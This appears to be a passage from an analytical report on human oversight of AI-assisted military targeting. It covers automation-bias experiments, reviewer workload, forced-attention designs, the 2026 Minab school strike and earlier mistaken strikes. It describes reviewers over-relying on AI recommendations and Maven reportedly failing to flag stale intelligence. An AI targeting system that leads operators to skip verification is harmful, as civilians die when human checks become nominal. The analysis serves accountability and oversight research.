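Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested something closer to an incomplete evidence record. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavor. The AI was wrong when it failed to recognize the most important ingredient and so left it off the list.

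Some participants got the list and explanations immediately. Others had to do something first, such as wait or make their own choice, a design known as a cognitive forcing function.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

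About half the people without AI found the missing ingredient, which was in the picture in front of them. Of those given a list that omitted it, 8% did. The reviewer of Building 17 is in a worse position, because the photograph of families going in and out is in an archive that nobody has opened, and a complete-looking list of E1 to E5 gives the reviewer no reason to search there.

The experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the explanation. It does show that a list of evidence with figures doesn't protect against an omission.

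### Checking an answer and solving the problem

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They propose this as a reason for the poor results, since most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

They illustrate this with two uses of highlighted text. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm it at once. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, which may end by calling the film terrible.

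Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the 24 where it didn't, the explanation never clearly helped people and AI together beat both the people alone and the AI alone. In the five where it did, the team beat both.

The sorting behind this striking pattern is open to question, because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable when they already knew the results. Bansal and colleagues, who included Weld, also list one of the five successes, a trivia experiment, among studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

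A stronger test is to vary how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues did this with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to choose which of four exits a path led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

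On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong advice. On large mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when they saw the route (the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.89 to 2.76 on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect). Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that people choose whether to check the route based on how much work it saves them. Checking saves little on a small maze, which is easy to solve directly, but a lot on a large one.

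The format of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the highlighted line changed color after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version, so some people in a larger group might.

These results mostly support Fok and Weld, with two qualifications. An explanation that people can check is of little use if checking it is no easier than doing the task unaided, as on the small mazes. People also have to look at the evidence, since forcing Buçinca and colleagues' participants to think helped them even though the explanations were the same.

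### What a reviewer could verify about Building 17

A reviewer cannot use any of the five items in the folder to verify that Building 17 is currently a militia store. As explanations, they are similar to the highlighted praise in the film review.

The record can support narrower checks, and some of them are cheap:

| Question | What the reviewer needs | How the answer bears on the nomination |
|---|---|---|
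| When did someone last observe the building's function? | The date of information for E1 | An old date weakens it |
| Do E2 and E3 share a source? | A lineage graph that reaches the source | A shared source removes a line of support |
| Does the summary match the reports? | The cited passages beside each sentence | A mismatch means that someone must rewrite it |
| Who uses the building now? | A recent image or a new report | This could confirm or refute it |

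The checks in the first three rows can show that a case is weaker than it looked, as when a reviewer finds the common origin. But a reviewer who finds no flaw still doesn't know what the building is, and learning that usually requires evidence from outside the folder. Fok and Weld note the same limit in a maze problem, where an illegal route shows that the AI's argument has failed but doesn't prove that no legal route exists.

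This limit is less serious for a reviewer, who can send the nomination back, than for the participants in most of these experiments, who had to choose an answer. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is bad. In targeting, that mistake may let a real store survive for another day, which can do harm, but the cell can fix the case and try again.

The maze results also suggest displaying the checks as short labels. A single entry labeled "one person, two reports" is like the line that changes color at the wall, while two full reports that the reviewer has to compare are more like the written directions. Both contain the same information, but a busy reviewer is much more likely to use the label.

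Whoever finds a flaw then has to convince others. Fok and Weld draw on older research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on group problem solving. A member with the correct answer can persuade the group only if the others know enough to recognize it and the member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An analyst can use a graph to show in a minute that pieces of evidence share an origin, but would find it much harder to defend a feeling that the building looks like a home.

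### How long the reading takes

Reading takes time even when the display is good. Suppose a command has 1,000 nominations with five items each, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each item. Reading them all would take about 167 hours. To finish in a day, the command would need seven people reading around the clock, or 21 people each working one eight-hour shift.

| Time per nomination | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 | Eight-hour shifts |
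|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 3 |
| 10 minutes, to read five items | 167 | 21 |
| 30 minutes, to read them, search for images and make a call | 500 | 63 |

This assumes one reader per nomination. If four intelligence agencies each read everything, they would need 667 hours in total. A normal vetting session of 20 targets is more manageable and would take one reader a little over three hours.

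Software lets a small staff handle more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If those 20 people also had to read the evidence for 1,000 nominations, each would spend over eight hours on that alone. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

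Reports about Israel's operations in Gaza raised the same concern. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to help search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early press accounts said operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article, think those accounts were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and don't examine the evidence themselves.

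The disagreement matters for the design of evidence records. If reviewers had only seconds, they couldn't have read any record. If commanders had set a low threshold, a reviewer could read the whole record, apply the threshold correctly and still approve a weak case. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about organizations that instruct staff, in their procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an error that no display will correct.

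Reviewers in a headquarters might do better or worse than those in the laboratory. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds over a review and a minute over a logic question, so their haste was realistic for a busy targeting cell. They were working for small bonuses, and a reviewer who knows that lives are at stake may take more care. But the researchers told participants after every question whether they had been right, which helps people learn when to distrust the AI, and a targeting cell rarely gets such feedback.

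The AI also made frequent errors, on 16% of the reviews, 20% of the mazes and 25% of the meals. A good targeting system might be wrong less often, which could make reviewers less alert. A reviewer might, for example, reach Building 17 after 200 sound nominations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

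### Designs that force attention

If people tend not to examine the evidence unprompted, software can make them do so. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways:

- Participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to make a choice first, and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

As a group, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice about the ingredient only modestly (by 0.36 standard deviations), and none did significantly better than the others.

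A targeting cell could adopt the second design by showing a reviewer recent images of Building 17 and asking what it is before revealing the words "militia store." The 30-second wait would be easier to add and would take about eight reviewer-hours for 1,000 nominations, but the reviewer might spend that time on something else.

**Blocking warnings.** Software could refuse to accept an approval until someone has dealt with a specific problem, such as a date of information older than the command's cut-off. The experiments didn't test this directly. The closest evidence is the maze line that changed color, which suggests that people respond well to a warning that identifies the exact fault, but that line gave no false alarms. Reviewers would soon click through a warning that appeared on half of all nominations without reading it, so a command would have to limit blocking to a few serious faults.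 For E1, the software could require a new observation or a named officer's written reason for proceeding without one.

**Required counter-evidence.** Doctors sometimes use checklists that make them rule out another diagnosis. A targeting tool could similarly require the approver to enter the best evidence that Building 17 is not a militia store. Bansal and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which the AI highlighted the words supporting each possible answer. In their pilot study, this seemed to make people rely less on wrong advice than a one-sided explanation did, but it also helped less when the AI was right. In the main study, the two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy.

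They then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People were less inclined to agree with the AI in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, as they could doubt the AI and still not know the right answer. A reviewer who only has to withhold approval might benefit more. The design would also miss errors made with high confidence, such as the 98% score for Building 17 that counted one person twice.

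A separate team could audit a random sample of nominations, spending two hours on each to open every source, search for contrary images and call partner services. Auditing 5% of 1,000 nominations would take 100 hours. The chance of picking at least one badly flawed nomination would be about 40% if 10 of the 1,000 were badly flawed, and over 90% if 50 were. Audits are therefore much better at revealing a common fault, such as stale database entries, than at catching a single bad target.

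Audits might make ordinary reviewers more careful. The nearest evidence is a maze study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People followed wrong advice less often when offered the higher sum. The incentive in an audit would be the reviewer's reputation rather than money. If nobody ever learns what the building was, auditors can judge only whether the reviewer checked the evidence properly.

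Users may resist all of these designs. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forced-thinking versions as more complex, and that higher ratings for trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A command that chooses the version its staff like best may well get the one with which they miss the most errors. The study also found that the benefit of forced thinking was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

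## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The case is a real counterpart to Building 17, because an old database entry listed the site as military while evidence that its function had changed was stored elsewhere in the US intelligence system.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and other news organizations, so parts of it may be wrong.

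### From naval compound to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood next to a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as one compound, according to CNN reporting summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

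*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that described a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites CNN's description of a December 2025 image in which people seemed to be playing in the yard.

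The school could be found through public sources, without satellite imagery. It had its own website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti, citing Reuters, writes that a scan of Iranian business listings also turned it up.

### The 2019 note

An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the authoritative target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the database, which still classified the building as a naval facility.

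Accounts differ on whether anyone ignored the analyst. The Los Angeles Times reported that the information never reached commanders, but Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he expected the Pentagon's report to explain "why the analyst's concerns were ignored." Connecting the systems might have been a sufficient remedy if the people who maintained the entry never saw the note, but it would not have helped if someone saw it and left the entry alone.

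Kaine also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target. Targeteers can send a change request to the office responsible for the entry, but it isn't publicly known whether the analyst was a targeteer or whether anyone sent a request.

The later reviews are harder to explain than the lost note. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If the report is right, the imagery dated from 2019 and should have revealed a school, because the entrances, play area and painted walls were all visible by 2018. The reviewers may have checked only that the buildings still stood at the listed coordinates, not what people used them for.

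The level of detail in the database could also explain the error. The commentator dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that the whole compound had one facility number from before 2013, and that an old war plan included an aimpoint on the building that later became the school. This is a guess, but it would explain how several reviews could miss the change. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the compound was still a naval base while the school remained part of the target.

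### MIDB and MARS

The uncorrected database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, MIDB was built in the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Its planned successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work. The transition is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. More automation would make it easier to keep thousands of entries current, but it would have helped in Minab only if MARS also took in notes from the tool the analyst used.

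An outdated entry can stay in the database for years without causing harm. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that once analysts list a building as a possible target, it may not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike. When a war approaches, the entries for a whole country therefore need checking at the same time, when the staff who check them are busiest.

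### The warnings before the strike

According to Yuan's summary of CNN's July 7 report, both databases, MIDB and MARS, warned users that information on targets in Iran had to be updated before use. Common Dreams, summarizing the same report, writes that senior officials received messages that the intelligence was years old and that the targets "needed to be re-vetted." The New Arab says the alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets.

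Senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

According to Yuan, Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts didn't have time to update everything. They first updated "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, many lower-tier targets still had old information, some of it a decade old.

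This order made military sense because an old location for a mobile launcher is useless. But it left fixed buildings until last, and a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. An outdated entry for a building can therefore lead to a strike on whoever has moved in, whereas one for a launcher probably wastes a missile.

The published accounts describe warnings about Iranian targets in general and don't establish that any warning singled out the Minab site. If the same alert appeared on a large part of the target list, commanders couldn't have used it to tell a harmless old entry from a dangerous one, but they could still have held back every target that carried it. Each joint force sets an intelligence cut-off date for this purpose. The date set for Iran by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, isn't public.

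It is also unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but vetting by the agencies is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

### The strike and the number of dead

The US and Israeli strikes began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Bloomberg, as summarized by Erfan, reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds.

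Estimates of the number of dead vary:

| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Two dozen US senators, citing press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Erfan, partly from Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Iranian state media first reported around 150 dead and soon raised the total to 168, according to Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). The figure of 168 later appeared as the number of children alone, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. No public list of names existed when the Daily News account was published in July.

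### What a complete lineage graph would have contained

If Central Command had kept a perfect lineage graph for the Minab nomination, a reviewer could have traced the conclusion "this is a naval facility" back to the MIDB entry, the office that maintained it and the images behind it. The graph would not have included the 2019 note, because nobody used it.

| Evidence | Where it was | In a complete lineage graph? |
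|---|---|---|
| The naval facility entry | MIDB | Yes |
| The warning about old data | MIDB and MARS | Yes, if the graph included the entry's status |
| The later reviews | Not public | Yes, if staff logged them as part of the entry's history |
| The 2019 note | A tool with no link to MIDB | No |
| The school's website | The public internet | No |

The later reviews could have done harm in such a graph, because a reviewer who saw that staff had looked at the entry several times since 2019 might reasonably have trusted it more. The reviewer would have needed to see what each check examined, and when someone had last observed the building's function, to know that the checks meant little.

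A search by location would have had a better chance of finding the note. Before approving the target, staff or software could have looked up its coordinates in every intelligence system they could reach, including those not linked to the target database. They could have found the note this way only if they had access to the tool that held it. A web search for schools near the coordinates might have been enough.

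A graph could also have shown how old the data was, but commanders reportedly knew that already. In the Minab case, better lineage would probably have been much more useful to an investigator who wanted to know which version of the entry each reviewer saw.

### Rival accounts of the cause

Officials first attributed the strike to human error in maintaining the database. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who had missed the changes in the imagery or failed to record the school. They described Minab as a deliberate target, which Central Command had probably kept on a list compiled over decades. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare far more images and public records than analysts can.

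Klare's account of a preliminary Central Command assessment gives software a larger role. According to Klare, US intelligence maps failed to show the school's conversion, and the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts can be true if the software drew its list from the old database, but they differ on whether people or a program proposed the site for this attack.

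Bloomberg's investigation, published by September, attributed the strike to a combination of failures. According to Erfan, officials involved in the internal review blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the site, and it did not, which would be an error of omission. Erfan's headline states that the Pentagon blames AI, a much stronger claim than the article supports.

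Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't contradict the claim about overreliance, since Maven may have worked as designed while its users counted on a check it didn't perform. Expecting such a check wasn't absurd, because Palantir's brochure for Target Workbench advertises warnings about the age of intelligence.

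Bloomberg's account also seems to conflict with CNN's, because in one the software gave no warning and in the other commanders bypassed several warnings. The most likely explanation is that the databases carried a general warning about old data, but nothing pointed out the specific signs of a school. This is only a guess until the Pentagon publishes its report.

Staffing is the other part of Bloomberg's explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 working days to check 1,000, and ten people would need about two. The reduced team almost certainly couldn't have given the whole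 list even a quick look during the weeks of planning, which the old team could have done.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

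The outdated database entry is the best-supported cause because every account includes it. But an outdated entry leads to a strike only if nobody checks it, and on that point the reports of haste and bypassed warnings matter more than the database. The evidence for overreliance on Maven is weaker because it rests on what officials told one news organization about an unpublished review. Even if Maven had raised another alert, commanders who had bypassed the others might have bypassed that one too.

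### Changes to Maven and to Central Command's procedure

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source intelligence, which could include material like the school's website. Central Command has also tightened its procedure for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

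These changes address the right weakness because they direct attention to evidence outside the nomination. No published figures show how many outdated entries the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise. It also isn't public whether Maven now searches the tool that held the 2019 note.

Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a converted building and a targeteer removes that building from the current strike list, the MIDB entry stays the same until the responsible office changes it. Another command, or the same one two years later, could draw the building from the database again. Like the analyst's note, the new finding would be correct but stored in the wrong system.

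The no-strike list has the same problem if it still shares MIDB's records, as it did in 2018. To close the gap, each confirmed flag would have to create a change request automatically, with a deadline and a named person to answer it. The target would stay off every target list in the meantime.

Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. Commanders can therefore still bypass an alert from the new checks for expediency, unless the tightened procedure prevents it.

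### The inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg, and one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The clues were in the military's own archives, according to Iron Mountain Daily News. President Trump publicly blamed Iran on March 7, ProPublica reported.

In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, an arrangement that usually gives investigators more independence, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

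A separate, more routine review, the battle damage assessment, stopped partway. The military normally carries out this assessment in three phases after a notable strike. The first two were finished within a week and established that the US had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this phase as of early July.

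Cohen's sources and the US official disagree about the reason. The official said that the independent investigation replaced the third phase and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One source said they could have, and that senior leaders didn't want a repeat of events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undercut Trump's claims of success and Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders. The DIA's director later lost his job.

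Whatever its cause, the delay mattered because commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the investigators' interviews to avoid similar mistakes. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to those interviews. Records that help investigators can also prevent later mistaken strikes, but only if the findings reach the people who review new target nominations.

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Two dozen Democratic senators gave Hegseth and the head of Central Command until July 20 to provide the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kaine followed on July 24 with seven questions, including who still had to approve the report and by what criteria. Trump, asked in July whether he would release the findings, said he didn't think there could be a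 conclusive report.

The administration has not formally accepted responsibility. In testimony, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Amnesty International has concluded that the US broke international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions.

In October, Bloomberg reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, after the elections, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

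## Reconstructing the evidence after other strikes

Governments have published findings on several mistaken strikes that preceded the one at Minab. With these findings, we can compare what investigators learned from the records with what reviewers could have known before the strikes. US forces have two kinds of inquiry into such strikes, and the more common one may establish that civilians died without explaining why staff chose the target.

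### Assessments and investigations

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), Instruction 3000.17, sets out the current US procedure. A regional command must promptly open a civilian harm assessment, the routine inquiry, when it has information that US operations may have caused civilian casualties, unless an official orders an investigation instead. When the only harm is damage to civilian buildings, each commander sets the criteria for opening an assessment.

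An assessment has four main steps:

1. A cell at the command collects reports of harm. It needs the date, time and place, and some indication that US forces were responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should try to contact whoever made the report.
2. In an initial review, staff look for duplicate reports and for US operations near that place and time. If they find no matching operation, they can recommend closing the case.
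3. If the case continues, staff gather all reasonably available information and write a report with their sources, results and lessons.
4. The commander or a deputy approves the report, sends it back or orders an investigation.

Anyone directly involved in the strike is barred from conducting the assessment, but the commander who approves the result may be responsible for the whole operation.

The military's own records can include the strike log, aircraft video, the target folder and staff chat messages from the operation. Staff must also consider outside sources, such as witnesses, aid groups and social media.

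The standard of proof is "more likely than not," but the department's explanation makes it slightly easier to meet than the phrase suggests. The standard is met if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that they didn't. Evenly balanced evidence is therefore enough for a finding of harm, and staff can make that finding without imagery.

A commander can order a formal investigation when an assessment leaves questions open, when someone may have broken the rules or when a case is especially complex. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) explains that this decision is largely at the commander's discretion unless someone suspects a war crime. The commander appoints an officer to investigate, who often has no other duties until the work is finished. Most of these investigations follow Army Regulation 15-6, which requires the greater weight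 of the evidence to support each finding. Evidence of a crime goes to criminal investigators.

Neither procedure guarantees that the case for the target is preserved. For each incident, commands must keep data such as the date, place, weapon, units involved and a description of the target. The required list doesn't include the evidence items behind the nomination or their dates of information.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

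On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office about 300 meters away. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July.

The CIA had the office's correct street address but not its coordinates. An officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, using maps that didn't show the office. The method was meant for navigating on the ground and was far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. Reviewers then checked the coordinates against databases that still listed the embassy at the address it left in 1996.

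Investigators were able to reconstruct how the officer had derived the position, and they found that no source placed the procurement office at those coordinates. A reviewer could have discovered this before the strike by asking where the coordinates came from.

US officials had visited the embassy's new building, but nobody had entered its address in the targeting databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the targeted building was the procurement office and telephoned colleagues about it before the attack, but the strike went ahead.

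### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On October 3, 2015, a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command released a redacted investigation in April 2016. Its investigators had interviewed more than 65 witnesses.

Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The gunship's crew entered the correct coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away from its usual position after coming under fire, and its sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital.

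The hospital was on the no-strike list, and Doctors Without Borders had sent its coordinates to US forces days earlier. But the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a communications failure kept them from receiving it in flight. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the list but didn't notice the match.

Radio traffic and interviews let investigators follow the error almost minute by minute. The same failure had cut off the gunship's live video to the headquarters. An automatic comparison of the final coordinates with the no-strike list might have helped, but even a perfect evidence record for the intended target wouldn't have, because it would have concerned another building.

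ProPublica reports that the US government apologized and offered families $6,000 for each person killed.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, including seven children. The military initially assessed that it had killed Islamic State militants preparing a bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*.

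That November, the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented the findings of a review. Staff had intelligence that attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed the aid worker's white Corolla for about eight hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Said attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law.

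Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and studied the drone video. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though visible to someone looking for one. He recommended better checks for children and a separate group to challenge the strike team's conclusions.

The most important evidence, security-camera footage from the aid worker's office, wasn't in the military's record. The footage showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water. The New York Times obtained it and published its investigation a week before the Pentagon admitted the mistake.

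Before the strike, the man's employer knew who he was, but the strike team didn't and believed that an attack was imminent. A search for the owners of the places where he stopped might have led to the charity, but the drone video alone couldn't identify him.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen. The charity had coordinated the trip with the Israeli military. Four days later the military published the findings of an inquiry led by a retired general, Yoav Har-Even.

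Drone operators had seen what they believed was a gunman on an aid truck. When the charity's cars left a warehouse, commanders wrongly concluded that armed men from Hamas were inside. The team attacking the cars didn't recognize them as the charity's, and the drone's camera couldn't pick up the logos on the roofs at night. The military found that the attack broke its procedures. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded others.

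The inquiry used the drone video to trace the sequence of attacks, but couldn't establish from it who was in the cars. The movement plan could have established that. Another part of the same military had the plan before the strike, but it hadn't reached the people who fired.

Australia, which lost a citizen in the attack, sent a retired air chief marshal, Mark Binskin, to examine Israel's response. The Israeli military showed him unedited drone footage that the public can't see. This is a limited form of outside review, because the military still decided what to show him.

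| Strike | Decisive fact | Who had it beforehand | Would a complete lineage graph have contained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Nothing but an estimate placed the office there | The CIA | Yes |
| Kunduz | The building was a protected hospital | The headquarters and the charity | Not if it covered only the intended target |
| Kabul | The driver was an aid worker | His employer | No |
| Gaza | The cars belonged to a coordinated aid convoy | Another part of the military | Only if staff had used the convoy's plan |

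In all four cases, someone had the decisive fact before the strike. Better lineage would have been most likely to help in Belgrade. In the other three, the main need was to search for information outside the nomination or to get it to the right people in time. But these are famous cases, and investigators examined them much more closely than they examine most strikes.

### Studies of casualty files

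The largest public study of ordinary cases is by the journalist Azmat Khan. For The New York Times in 2021, Khan analyzed 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The newspaper had obtained the assessments through requests and lawsuits. Khan also visited nearly 100 strike sites.

Across the 1,311 files, investigators had visited a site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing. The military identified mistaken identity as a factor in only 4% of cases. At the sites that Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The gap suggests that a file built from the same sources as the nomination can easily repeat the original error, though it isn't an exact measure of what the military missed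 because the samples differ.

Mahanty's study, a joint project of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and Columbia Law School, examined more than 220 formal investigations that Central Command had released. Investigators interviewed civilians in only one in five. In 78% of the Afghan cases, investigators confirmed that harm had occurred without an interview or a site visit, but establishing why it occurred is harder.

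One investigation concerned Naiz Mohamed, an Afghan man whom US soldiers killed in 2008 while he and his son were digging beside a road. The soldiers thought the two were planting a bomb. An inspection of the site found an irrigation trench, which four soldiers using several scopes could not see from their post. The investigating officer also interviewed people from Mohamed's family and community. The investigation took 40 days and produced more than 92 pages.

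Mahanty found that investigators suspected some initial reports had been falsified to conceal possible harm. He cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines in Iraq said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian.

In 2014 the military began using short assessments to handle a growing number of reports. Mahanty considers them useful because they make staff less likely to ignore a report, but argues that they leave out much of the explanation and many of the lessons found in full investigations.

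Outside reports matter a great deal in air campaigns. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) cites a military review which found that external sources had reported 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. Mahanty, however, writes that internal sources reported 88% of the incidents the military accepted in Iraq and Syria over the same years. The first figure counts casualties and the second counts incidents, so outsiders may have reported fewer but deadlier strikes. The two counts may also cover different operations.

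### RAND's review of US procedures

McNerney and colleagues at the research organization RAND conducted a review that Congress had required. They interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military planners and staff of aid and human rights groups, and examined casualty assessments, investigations and strike data.

They found that US forces couldn't always reconstruct an operation, because records were incomplete or no system could replay what had happened. Officials also rejected reports without seeking enough outside information, and in practice required more proof than their stated standard. That standard does little to help a family if staff expect video of bodies that are under rubble.

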